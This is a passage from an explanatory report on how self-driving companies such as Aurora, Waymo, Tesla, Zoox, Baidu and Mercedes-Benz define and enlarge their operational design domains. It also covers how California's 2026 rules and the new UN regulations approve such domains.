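| Third, autumn 2025 | Fort Worth to El Paso, including dust storms |
| Fourth, early 2026 | The return from El Paso, a route on to Phoenix, and rain, fog and heavy wind |

Aurora added night driving early because a truck that can drive only in daylight is idle for about half of the day. Driving in bad weather took longer to add and may have been worth more. In 2025, bad weather constrained Aurora's driverless trucks in Texas about 40% of the time. If "constrained" meant that the trucks could not run at all, removing every weather limit would increase their running time by 67% (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67). The real gain must be smaller, because some of the constraints were probably partial and Aurora does not list snow or ice among the conditions it added.

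Aurora said the fourth release tripled its driverless network to ten routes. It counted each direction separately, which is reasonable because the two carriageways of a motorway have different exits, slopes and roadworks. But two of the ten, the two directions between Dallas and Laredo, on the Mexican border, were not yet driverless. According to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), published the same day, trucks there had only just begun driving with supervision, and the company hoped to validate the route for driverless use by the end of March.

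#### Who is in the cab

Aurora moves a truck route from supervised to driverless operation much as Waymo does a city. Trained employees sit at the wheel until the company has enough evidence to operate without them. By the end of January 2026, Aurora's trucks had driven more than 4.5 million commercial miles, of which about 250,000 were driverless.

Even on the driverless routes, a person often sat in the cab. Aurora calls this person a "partner-requested observer" and does not count the observer as a driver. The main attraction of Aurora's 1,000-mile route between Fort Worth and Phoenix is that software can drive it without stopping to rest. US rules allow a solo driver 11 hours at the wheel before a 10-hour rest. At an average of 60 mph, the trip takes 16.7 hours without the rest and 26.7 with it, a saving of 37%. (Aurora puts it at nearly half, which may allow for meals and other stops.)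 However, an Aurora spokesperson told Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* that for the time being an observer would ride along and the trucks would follow the rules on working hours. Aurora therefore could not yet sell nonstop trips, although its software could drive the whole route without a break.

That had at least partly changed by the summer. In its second-quarter results, Aurora (2026) announced a second fleet, which uses a different truck and runs with nobody behind the wheel. The company expected to have 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of the year, up from ten in December 2025.

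#### Why one route is enough to start a business

A fixed route concentrates both customers and evidence on one road. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) puts Aurora's total at 440,000 miles by June. If the trucks had driven all those miles on the road from Dallas to Houston, which is about 240 miles long, they would have passed each point about 1,800 times, in most kinds of Texas weather and traffic. The same mileage spread evenly over a city with 3,000 miles of streets would amount to fewer than 150 passes of each point.

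The company can also find a customer who needs only a tiny domain, which is rare among taxi riders. Detmar Logistics hauls sand for oil wells along a 60-mile route in West Texas, 80% of which is on Interstate 20. Aurora plans to run trucks there for more than 20 hours a day, and Detmar doesn't need them to be able to drive in Houston as well.

The remaining 20% of that route is 12 miles of ordinary roads, which are the difficult part of a truck's domain. If the trucks can use only the interstate and a terminal beside it, somebody else has to haul each load to and from the terminal, which adds expense and delay. Aurora has therefore begun supervised deliveries to customers' premises, and its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes practice on slower streets in Houston and at a weigh station. A truck developer eventually has to handle the junctions and turning traffic that a robotaxi company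 faces from the start, and a truck is much harder to turn.

Paxton asks why self-driving trucks took a decade longer than people expected when the job is mostly driving down a highway along a known route. Stopping distance is probably part of the answer. If a loaded truck can brake at 4 m/s² on a dry road, the formula from the cut-in example gives a stopping distance of 120 metres from 65 mph, as much as a car needs on a wet road. The software has to recognise an obstacle at that distance, at night, on the first attempt. The truck also has to be legally allowed on the interstate. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state issued its first permits to test heavy self-driving trucks only in August 2026, to Aurora and its competitor Kodiak.

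Aurora argues that expanding to the rest of the country should now be quicker because American interstates are similar. It began work on the Laredo and Phoenix routes at nearly the same time, which partly supports the claim. But all its routes run through the warm south, and conditions on a mountain pass in winter are much less similar to those on Interstate 20.

#### How strong the evidence is

Aurora reports no collisions "attributed" to its software in 440,000 driverless miles. For that distance, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 7 such collisions per million miles. Aurora's count excludes crashes that it blames on others, so it can't be compared with Waymo's, which includes crashes regardless of fault.

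The business case also depends on forecasts. One route brought Aurora paying customers, but the revenue was far less than the cost of development. In 2025, Aurora had $3 million in revenue, and its operations used $581 million in cash. It expected $14 million to $16 million in revenue for 2026, more than half of it in the last quarter.

Kodiak started even more narrowly, running driverless trucks on private roads in the West Texas oilfields, where there is little public traffic. It is now moving to the highway. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company put its safety case for long-haul driving at 93% complete and planned a driverless launch by the end of the year. The figure measures work finished, but the risk may not be spread evenly over that work, and the last 7% could include the hardest claims to support.

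### Level 3 cars

Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot, a level 3 feature, in Germany in 2022. Its ODD combined a long list of limits:

- **Road:** motorways with clear lane markings, without tunnels or roadworks
- **Speed:** up to 60 km/h
- **Traffic:** dense, with a vehicle ahead to follow
- **Light and weather:** daylight and good weather

The version sold in California and Nevada had a similar limit of 40 mph. In December 2024 the German authorities approved a version for use at up to 95 km/h in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle.

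Following another vehicle makes the system's task easier. If a ladder is lying in the lane, the vehicle ahead will usually swerve around it, brake for it or hit it first, and that vehicle's speed gives some indication of what the road allows. The speed cap also helps, by limiting how far ahead the sensors have to be reliable. On a dry road the stopping distance is about 28 metres from 60 km/h and 63 metres from 95 km/h, so a 58% increase in speed more than doubles that range.

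These limits make the safety argument manageable, but they multiply when a customer tries to use the feature. Suppose a driver spends half of the time on motorways, 20% of that in slow, dense traffic, 70% of it in daylight and 85% of it in good weather. If the conditions are independent, the feature is available for

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.85 = 6% of driving time

Raising the speed cap so that half of motorway driving qualifies would increase this share to 15%. These figures are hypothetical, and actual use would vary by driver. A commuter who sits in the same jam every morning would use the feature for a larger share of their driving, while someone in the countryside might never be able to use it.

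A truck developer with the same 6% could look for freight that fits within it. A carmaker has to sell to people whose trips it doesn't control, and each buyer pays for the extra sensors and the backup steering and brakes whether or not they use them. BMW's level 3 feature, introduced in the 7 Series in March 2024, relaxed a different condition by working in the dark, but it also worked only up to 60 km/h.

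Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class in January 2026, and press reports at the time cited weak demand and high costs. The company turned its attention to a level 2 system that steers on city streets as well as motorways. This system is at a lower SAE level than Drive Pilot because the driver must watch the road, but buyers can use it on many more trips.

### Zoox and Baidu

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody on board can drive it. The company therefore first tests new streets and conditions in ordinary cars with its equipment and a trained driver. It then has to show that the evidence from those cars also applies to its own vehicle.

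Zoox expanded in stages. In March 2024 it extended its tests in Las Vegas and Foster City, California, to speeds of up to 45 mph, night driving and light rain. It opened to the public in September 2025 with free rides between fixed destinations on and around the Las Vegas Strip, and in a few San Francisco neighbourhoods that November. Fixed destinations give a robotaxi some of the advantages of a truck route, because the company can choose places where the car can stop safely and ignore the city's other kerbs.

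Baidu, the Chinese internet company, expanded its service area and hours together. When it began selling fully driverless rides in Wuhan in August 2022, five cars served 13 square kilometres between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. By 2024 the Wuhan service covered more than 3,000 square kilometres and ran around the clock in parts of the city. From February 2025, all of Baidu's rides in mainland China were driverless. It provided 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025.

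Like Waymo, Baidu started with a driverless domain so small that it could hardly have supported a business, then expanded it more than 200-fold in about two years. A very small first domain can therefore still grow quickly.

### Tesla

Tesla, by contrast, sells private owners a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which they can use on almost any road in the United States, by day or night. The owner has to watch the road throughout, so the system is level 2. Tesla also runs a robotaxi service in limited areas and has gradually removed its staff from those cars.

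Tesla's Robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with ten to twelve Model Ys and an employee in each. At first it ran from 6 a.m. to midnight and could close in bad weather. Tesla appears to have since removed the employees from most of the fleet, which took more than a year, according to the August 2026 article *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

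Tesla's driverless mileage, which the company calls "unsupervised", has grown quickly since then, from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). On 2 November the company opened in Fort Worth. A Chinese news report, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (IT之家, 2026), counts it as the seventh city with no staff in the car, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (闫, 2026), published the same day, gives a total of eight cities because it includes a service in California, which is not on the list of cities without staff.

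Tesla then launched its service in San Antonio on 9 November, with a service area of about 275 square miles, its largest at launch, according to DoNews' *特斯拉Robotaxi服务落地圣安东尼奥* (2026), an automatically generated news item. By early December, Tesla had extended its Austin area to the suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park, and its whole fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles by an outside count.

Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, reports a further milestone of ten million miles from 2 December, but notes that Tesla did not make clear whether the total includes supervised miles. If all the miles were driverless, the fleet would have driven nine million in the 90 days since the September announcement, or 100,000 a day, about six times its average pace in August. A fleet of 1,300 cars could do this at 77 miles per car per day, but it seems more likely that the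 total includes both supervised and driverless miles.

#### Why the supervised product's reach is not a driverless ODD

Tesla owners can use Full Self-Driving in most of the country, while Tesla's driverless service covers parts of eight cities. The larger area doesn't show where the cars can operate without a driver, because a person using Full Self-Driving still performs part of the driving task.

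A little arithmetic shows how much that person can hide. The crash rate with supervision is roughly

supervised crash rate = rate of dangerous mistakes × share that the person fails to correct

Suppose the software makes 50 dangerous mistakes per million miles, or one every 20,000 miles, and drivers correct 98% of them. The cars then crash once per million miles, less often than the average driver. Without a driver, the same software would crash 50 times per million miles. In another town, where the streets suit it, the software might make one dangerous mistake in two million miles. An owner driving through both towns would see the car drive well nearly all the time, but the company could remove the driver only in the second town.

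Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so it can't use the domain of Tesla's supervised system. Tesla has said that customers might receive the first Cybercabs by the end of 2026, but Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, argues that buyers would not be able to use them. The supervised system's reach is not an ODD for driverless use, so its availability in Montana doesn't mean that a Cybercab could drive there.

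### The dispute over where to begin

Waymo, Zoox, Baidu and Aurora each began driverless operation in a small domain and then enlarged it. Tesla set out to build a system that could drive nearly everywhere under human supervision, and to remove the need for supervision later.

#### The case for a small driverless domain

The best evidence for the robotaxi approach is Waymo's safety record. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 271 million driverless miles, and nobody has published comparable results for a system that began with supervised driving across a broad domain. Waymo's commercial record is also substantial. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026.

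Evidence from a small domain is also easier to interpret, because nobody is at the wheel to take over. In earlier stages, when someone can take over, that person is a trained employee. A customer who takes over in a private car may have seen a hazard or just be impatient with a slow lorry, and customers tend to switch the system off before they reach places where they expect trouble.

The objection to expanding city by city is cost. Each city needs mapping, depots, staff and months of tests, and Hubbard adds that Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. A company could make each small domain safe and still never earn enough to expand to the next hundred.

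#### The case for a general driver

Supporters of Tesla's approach can point to the range of conditions its cars encounter. If a dangerous situation occurs once every ten million miles, a supervised fleet that drives a billion miles a year would encounter it 100 times a year, in every climate, while Waymo's driverless cars would have encountered it about 27 times in their whole history. That is a large advantage for a system that learns from examples. Owners will also face many conditions that no engineer had listed.

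The speed of Tesla's recent launches is further evidence. In under a year and a half, the company went from a dozen cars to more than 1,300, and from one city to eight without staff. Kothari contrasts this with Waymo, which took ten years to drive its first ten million miles. The comparison makes Tesla look better than it should, because Tesla started a decade later with far better computers and may be counting supervised miles. Even on a cautious reading, though, Tesla is adding cities quickly.

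All eight of those cities are in Texas and Florida, which restrict driverless cars less than many other states and get little snow. Owners have used the supervised system on winter roads for years, but this has not yet led to a driverless service in a cold city, where a general driver should have its clearest advantage over one developed in Phoenix.

#### What would settle it

In practice the two approaches have become more alike. Tesla's driverless service operates within a mapped boundary and expands city by city, and Waymo starts with supervised driving in each new city. They still differ in who supervises, for how long, and how much evidence the public sees before and after human supervision ends.

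During that period, a company that relies on people to catch mistakes needs enough of them, and they need to be alert. A former manager in Tesla's vehicle testing programme has alleged in a lawsuit in Houston that the operation was severely understaffed, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. No court has tested the claim.

Crash rates could settle much of the argument. A million driverless miles is too few, because even with no injury crashes, the upper bound on the injury crash rate would be 3 per million miles, barely below the human benchmark of 3.25 in Austin. Ten million miles would be enough for a useful comparison, since human drivers in Austin would have about 33 injury crashes over that distance and cars as safe as Waymo's would have about 7. Tesla may already have driven that far without staff, or may soon. If it published its driverless mileage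 by city, outsiders could compare it with the federal crash reports and see whether the general driver is as safe as its supporters believe.

Until then, the small-domain approach has better evidence of safety, and Tesla's has suggestive evidence of faster expansion. Evidence of speed is no substitute for evidence of safety, but if a system turned out to be both safe and quick to expand, companies would have a very good reason to change the order in which they work.

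### Maps, sensors and learned driving

These choices affect a domain's growth mainly by adding to the cost of covering each new street or kind of weather, though people often argue about them as matters of principle.

The work of mapping every mile of road in detail used to be a strong argument against relying on maps, but that work is shrinking. Aurora now needs a person to drive a route only once, after which software produces much of the map with little or no human help. Several hundred miles of a truck route take a day. Tesla aims to drive without such a survey, which would save that day of work, but it still has to find out whether its cars drive safely on those roads, and that takes much longer than a day with or without a map.

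A vehicle's sensors affect which weather it can drive in more than which areas it can cover. Before Aurora opened the route to El Paso, it had to show that its trucks could handle dust storms. Aurora's *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that its combination of sensors can see twice as far through dense dust as cameras can. Suppose that cameras can detect a stopped vehicle in the dust at 60 metres and the full set of sensors at 120. For the truck in the earlier example, braking at 4 m/s² after half a second, the highest safe speed is then 72 km/h with cameras and 105 km/h with the full set. A camera-only truck could still make the trip, but it would be driving slower than the interstate traffic behind it. Aurora has an interest in this result, and the factor of two may not apply in other conditions, such as rain or fog.

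Tesla's robotaxis use cameras and no lidar. This hardware is cheap enough to put in every car Tesla sells, and the company's strategy depends on the wide driving experience those cars supply. Relying on cameras may limit the robotaxis' domain in thick dust, but that experience helps expand it in other ways.

In end-to-end learning, which Tesla also uses, one large neural network turns camera images into driving commands, and engineers improve it mainly by giving it more examples. They don't have to write separate routines for toll gates or roundabouts, so adding a new condition can take little work. But the company still has to repeat its old tests after each change, and a larger domain means more tests to repeat. Developers with other designs have this problem too, to a lesser degree. Aurora ran more than four million tests before it cleared its fourth release.

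### Companies by attribute

The dates in this table differ because companies announce some limits only when they change them.

| Company | Places and roads | Hours, light and weather | Person in the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, California | November 2026: city and rural roads in the permitted area; no freeways | August 2026: all hours, rain and fog; no widespread snow or ice | August 2026: none needed |
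| Tesla robotaxi | November 2026: parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida without staff | June 2025, with staff on board: 6 a.m. to midnight; could close in bad weather | November 2026: none in those eight cities |
| Zoox | November 2025: parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco | March 2024, in tests: day and night, light rain | November 2025: none |
| Baidu, Wuhan | 2024: more than 3,000 square kilometres | 2024: all hours in parts of the city | February 2025: none |
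| Aurora | February 2026: interstates and some surface streets between Texas and Phoenix | February 2026: day and night, rain, fog, heavy wind | July 2026: none behind the wheel in the second fleet |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot, Germany | 2025: motorways, up to 95 km/h, behind another vehicle | 2025: daylight, good weather | 2025: owner ready to take over; January 2026: left out of the revised S-Class |
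| BMW 7 Series, Germany | March 2024: motorways, up to 60 km/h | March 2024: day and night | March 2024: owner ready to take over |

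## How regulators approve a domain and its enlargement

A company that considers its vehicles ready for a new condition may still need a regulator's permission to operate them in it. On 28 April 2026, California adopted new rules that set minimum test mileages and list the changes that need approval. Two months later, governments at the United Nations adopted rules that rely more on audits and the safety case than on fixed thresholds.

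### California's deployment permit

A company needs a deployment permit from the DMV to operate driverless vehicles on California's roads outside a testing programme. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to identify the ODD, certify that its vehicles can't drive themselves outside it, list the common conditions they can't handle reliably, and explain how a vehicle recognises weather bad enough to require a minimal risk condition. A company that excludes heavy rain, for example, has to explain how its vehicles measure rain.

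The company must test its vehicles before it applies, first with a driver on board and then without one. The California DMV requires at least 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to its announcement of the rules. The company must drive these miles "throughout the intended operational design domain". A truck developer may do much of its testing in other states, but at least 100,000 of its driverless miles must be in California. Aurora could probably count some of its Texas miles if the roads are comparable and it files California's reports for them.

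California itself also sets part of a driverless truck's domain. These trucks must keep to specified routes that are legal for their size and weight. They may not use local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, except on a direct route between depots, fuel stations or other non-residential sites. A truck may leave its route when safety requires it to keep moving, but not to deliver a load on time.

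The application costs $3,275. The DMV has 30 business days to tell the company whether the application is complete, and another 30 to ask for corrections. The DMV must approve the application if the company has submitted everything required and has done enough testing to satisfy it that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk. It cannot approve an application for driverless vehicles until 30 days after giving public notice.

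The permit does not expire, so a company with a good record might never have to apply again unless it wants to change something. The list of changes that need approval therefore determines how often the DMV reviews the company's evidence.

### Changes that need approval

Section 228.12 of the rules lists seven kinds of change. The examples here are mostly invented.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
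| A different level of automation | A level 3 car becomes level 4 |
| A different type of road | A service on city streets adds freeways |
| A maximum speed more than 15 mph higher | From 45 to 65 mph |
| A different geographic area | A robotaxi company adds a county |
| Removal of a restricted condition | Waymo asks to drive on snow without a driver |
| A new make or model of vehicle | Waymo adds the Ojai to its Jaguars |
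| Different days or hours | A daytime service starts running at night |

For any of these changes, a light-vehicle company must test for at least 25,000 miles and submit a description of its updated safety case. It may not deploy the change until the DMV approves it.

The 15 mph allowance is generous. A company with a permit for 45 mph could raise its maximum to 60 mph without seeking approval, as long as it stayed on the same types of road. That would lengthen the stopping distance on a dry road from 39 to 65 metres, according to the stopping formula from the cut-in example. But the company can't keep adding 15 mph, because the rule measures the increase from the speed on the approved permit.

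The required mileage doesn't depend on how difficult the change is. Read literally, the rules require the same 25,000 miles from a company that wants to operate an hour later as from one that wants to start driving in snow. That is probably too much for the extra hour and certainly too little for snow.

Software updates and fleet size are not on the list, although Waymo's internal readiness decisions cover both. The DMV has a practical reason to leave out updates, since a review lasting several weeks would delay safety fixes. But a company could replace most of its driving software within an unchanged ODD, and the DMV's approval would then rest on evidence about a system no longer in use.

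### What the test miles can establish

If a company completes the minimum mileage without a crash, the rule of three gives these upper bounds on its crash rate.

| Application | Minimum test miles | Upper bound, 3/n (per million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-speed vehicle, first permit or amendment | 10,000 | 300 |
| Light vehicle, amendment | 25,000 | 120 |
| Light vehicle, first permit | 50,000 | 60 |
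| Heavy truck, amendment | 250,000 | 12 |
| Heavy truck, first permit | 500,000 driverless, plus 500,000 with a driver | 6, from the driverless miles |

A company would need to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars beat Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. That is 16 times the 50,000-mile minimum for a first permit. A fleet with ten times the benchmark crash rate would still have a 15% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash.

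The miles driven for an amendment may be even weaker evidence about driverless safety, because the company can complete all 25,000 with a trained person on board who prevents some crashes.

There is even less evidence about any one condition. If fog makes up 1% of the driving, only 500 of 50,000 miles are in fog, and having no crashes in those 500 miles is compatible with a rate of up to 6,000 crashes per million miles. The rules set no minimum mileage for each condition and don't specify how much of an amendment's mileage must be in the new part of the domain. A company adding a district could spread its 25,000 miles across the whole enlarged ODD and drive only a few thousand of them in the district.

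The mileage is more useful for measuring events that happen often. Suppose a company's cars get stuck once every 2,000 miles. They should get stuck about 25 times in 50,000 miles, and from that count the DMV could be fairly confident that the true rate was between one in 1,350 miles and one in 3,100. Applicants with a level 4 or 5 system must report hard braking and immobilised vehicles over the previous 12 months, as well as collisions. Level 3 applicants report system failures instead of immobilised vehicles.

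The minimum also keeps out companies that have hardly driven in the state. It isn't much of an obstacle to other companies, since 50 cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in ten days.

### What the safety case adds

Since the miles can't establish that a vehicle is safe, the safety case has to. The company's description of it must cover five subjects:

- functional safety, which concerns faults in hardware and software
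- the safety of the intended function, which concerns hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that works as designed but can't see into low sun
- the safety of the artificial intelligence
- cybersecurity
- operational safety

The evidence for an amendment can come from simulation as well as from the road. A company that wanted to add snow to its domain could combine a modest number of miles driven in snow with simulated tests, and explain why the simulator's results apply to real snow. This is a better basis for a decision than 25,000 miles alone, but reviewers must be able to recognise a weak argument. The DMV may ask for more information and may consult outside experts.

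The rules set no maximum crash rate, so the department must decide what risk is "unreasonable", mainly from the company's own description of its safety case. AAMVA (2026), the association of American officials who register vehicles and license drivers, has urged the federal government to have independent experts review every safety case and companies publish a summary that leaves out commercial secrets. Publication would help outsiders most where the evidence is most limited, because they could see whether a claim about fog was based on 500 miles or 500,000.

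### Waymo's approvals in California

Before a robotaxi company with a DMV permit can charge for driverless rides, the California Public Utilities Commission must approve its plan for protecting passengers. The plan must cover how passengers find the right car, how they reach the company during a ride, and what happens if someone outside the car threatens them. These measures must work for passengers with disabilities.

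The California Public Utilities Commission gives the history of both kinds of approval in its August 2026 letter to Waymo.

| Area | DMV approval | Application to the commission | Commission approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
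| More of the Peninsula and the Bay Area, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| More of Northern and Southern California; the Ojai vehicle | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 |

(For the third approval, another of the commission's documents gives 1 May 2025.)

The commissioners themselves decided on the first application, which took 241 days. Later changes go to the commission's staff, who check only whether the revised passenger safety plan meets the existing requirements. The staff approved the second and third applications in 42 and 54 days. Opponents of the second application asked the commissioners to review its approval, and the commissioners upheld it in June 2024.

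The fourth took 198 days. On 1 May 2026, the staff asked Waymo how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protects riders during a major disruption, such as the San Francisco power outage. Waymo replied two weeks later, and the approval came three months after that. Waymo was responsible for part of the nine months between the DMV's decision and the commission's, because it took 68 days to apply.

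All four DMV approvals came before the April 2026 rules, so the new mileage requirements did not apply to them. Waymo had far more experience than those rules require anyway. The 25,000-mile requirement will first be tested when a company with a small fleet wants to add something difficult to its domain.

### San Diego's protest

The fourth approval covered territory in Southern California, and San Diego's public transit agency, the Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), protested. MTS argued that stopped Waymo cars could block buses and trolley tracks, as they had blocked public transport during the San Francisco outage. It also argued that Waymo would harm the taxi industry, which MTS regulates, and that cities and counties should have a say in whether driverless services operate there. Its taxi advisory committee made a similar argument about jobs and small businesses.

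The commission's staff rejected both protests without deciding whether the concerns were justified. Protesters cannot reopen a policy at this stage if the commissioners have already settled it. According to Waymo's reply, the commissioners considered local control when they created the programme and declined to give municipalities a veto because it would lead to rules that differ from place to place. The staff referred policy questions to a separate rulemaking, where the commission is still considering them, and road safety questions to the DMV.

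Neither review has to weigh a delay to public transit if nobody is hurt, although much of the burden would fall on MTS. The DMV asks whether the vehicles pose an unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The 40-minute delay that a stopped Waymo car caused an ambulance during the outage is clearly relevant to that test, but an equally long delay to a trolley full of commuters probably isn't, unless someone is hurt. The commission's staff considers Waymo's passengers, who don't include the people on the trolley.

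A local veto would close this gap, but it would have large drawbacks. A ride from San Francisco to San José on ordinary streets, which Waymo's cars have had to use since November, passes through about a dozen other cities. If one of them refused, the company might have to cut the service in two. Some cities would also probably use a veto to protect taxi drivers from competition, which has little to do with where an ADS can drive safely. The transit agency's first complaint concerns particular places, such as trolley crossings, and a power to set conditions there would address it with much smaller drawbacks.

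Under the 2026 rules, a company must send local authorities its ODD, its starting date, its operating hours and a list of every public road it will use. The authorities can object, but the company doesn't need their consent. Their only direct power over the cars is the temporary emergency geofence. AAMVA suggests a middle course, in which local authorities could tell companies about requirements at particular locations, such as school zones and roadworks.

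### Two UN regulations

Countries also differ in whether an authority must approve a vehicle before a company can sell it. The European Union requires this approval, while in the United States manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. The UN's forum for vehicle standards therefore adopted two parallel texts on 24 June 2026, each under its own treaty.

| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
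|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Effect | Authorities approve vehicles and recognise each other's approvals | Each country decides how to put the rules into its own law |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not yet in force | In the treaty's register since 24 June 2026 |

According to UNECE, twelve parties to the 1998 Agreement voted for the global regulation, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and three abstained. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, explains that each country should then begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text. A country that finds it can't do so has to notify the forum and give the reason.

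UN News expected the new rules to enter into force in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*), but the treaty procedure for Regulation 185 takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027.

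#### Describing the ODD

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists what a manufacturer must describe about an ODD: its geographic limits, road types, road conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, traffic and other road users. The list is close to the structure of ISO 34503 and goes further than California's definition, which doesn't mention other road users.

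The negotiators did not agree on a common vocabulary for these descriptions, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists an ODD taxonomy among the subjects that the original texts leave out. A second working group is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to propose amendments. Until then, manufacturers can define terms such as "heavy rain" differently. This matters more under Regulation 185 than in California, because one country's authority may have to accept another country's approval even if it is based on an unfamiliar description.

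#### Tests and the standard of safety

The manufacturer must show that its ADS is free from unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). That standard is higher than average human driving, so Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes doesn't by itself prove that its cars meet it. A simulated comparison with an attentive driver is closer to what the standard requires, although it covers only the scenarios engineers chose.

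Besides the safety case, the UN rules rely heavily on the manufacturer's safety management system, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Auditors check this system, which is how the company organises its work from development until the vehicles leave service.

The authority can also run its own confirmatory tests. Under the European Commission's proposal, the assessor chooses scenarios to suit the system, its ODD and its safety case. According to UNECE, the scenarios can lie inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. An authority could test a car whose ODD excludes snow on a snowy track to check that it will not drive itself. In California, the company only has to certify that its cars would not drive themselves in such conditions.

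#### Monitoring after approval

Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must investigate serious events, report them to the authorities, and use what it learns to update its list of hazards. Each vehicle must also record data about how the ADS performs. Monitoring can uncover faults that are too rare to appear in a test of practical length. A fault that occurs on average once every 200,000 miles would probably appear about five times in a fleet's first million driverless miles, but a company that tested for only 50,000 miles would have a 78% chance of missing it.

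This helps only if companies count events the same way. The negotiators' draft guidance includes thresholds for what counts as a critical event, but the forum doesn't plan to adopt the guidance until March 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The first manufacturers could therefore apply under Regulation 185 before the authorities have agreed on how to interpret it.

### Whether a new place enlarges the domain

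California requires approval for every new geographic area. UN negotiators have considered a different rule, which follows from treating the ODD as a set of conditions instead of a map.

According to UNECE's proposed *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (July and August 2026), a manufacturer might not need to change its ODD when it expands into a new area within the existing limits. It would first have to consider the conditions there. If the area has different traffic laws, or if people there drive differently in ways the manufacturer hasn't shown its ADS can handle, the manufacturer would have to amend the safety case.

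Suppose the small-town robotaxi service described earlier wants to open in a second town 30 km away, with the same kinds of road, weather and traffic. In California it would need an amended permit, 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. Under the proposed guidance, it might need only to check the second town against its ODD and record the result. That result would depend largely on how the company had written its ODD. The original specification limits the service to the area inside the first town's ring road, which excludes the second town however similar it is. A company that expected to expand would describe the kinds of road instead.

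An attribute list is never complete, which weakens the case for the UN approach. A second town's streets might drain badly, for example, and the ODD description need not show it. California's rule requires somebody to examine each new place even when its description is identical. If the list were complete, the UN approach would make sense, because a company that has proved its cars can handle roundabouts, cyclists and moderate rain would learn little by proving it again 30 km away, and 25,000 miles would prove little anyway.

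A reasonable compromise would be to require less for places that closely resemble the existing domain and more for those that differ. AAMVA also favours expansion in stages, suggesting that companies first certify a limited ODD in a controlled, well-mapped environment and then enlarge it as evidence accumulates.

The two systems may also come to treat new vehicle models differently. In California, a company needs approval for each new model. British officials have suggested that authorities could approve an ADS under Regulation 185 as a separate unit, as they do with tyres and lamps. A supplier then wouldn't have to repeat the whole assessment for every vehicle that uses the system. The officials acknowledge that dividing the requirements between the supplier and the vehicle manufacturer would be difficult, and that legal responsibility would be unclear. At least some tests would also have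 to use the complete vehicle, because braking differs between vehicles.

### The EU, Britain, China and Florida

The European Union's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows authorities to approve the ADS of a fully automated vehicle, but manufacturers could initially build approved vehicles only in small series. In 2026 the EU began to lift this limit, starting with automated valet parking, in which the driver gets out and the car parks itself.

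The amending text on EUR-Lex gives two reasons for starting with valet parking. Companies already have systems ready for large-scale production, and UN rules on steering and braking now cover cars that either a person or an ADS can drive. Manufacturers will have to meet additional technical requirements before they can sell these cars in unlimited numbers. Parking is also an easy first step because the cars move slowly and can usually stop without endangering anyone behind.

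A limit on the number of vehicles reduces the harm if the safety case turns out to be wrong, though unlike an ODD it doesn't make any individual trip safer. Suppose an approved model has an undetected fault that causes one injury per million miles, and each car drives 30,000 miles a year. A thousand such cars would injure about 30 people a year, and 100,000 would injure about 3,000. California's list of changes has no such limit, so a company there can multiply its fleet without a new application.

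Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard like the UN's, based on careful and competent human drivers. It also gives local government the power that San Diego wanted, because the local authority that licenses taxis must consent before the government can issue a permit for a driverless service that resembles a taxi. Britain will therefore provide some evidence on whether local consent produces a patchwork, or whether most authorities agree and use the negotiation to obtain conditions.

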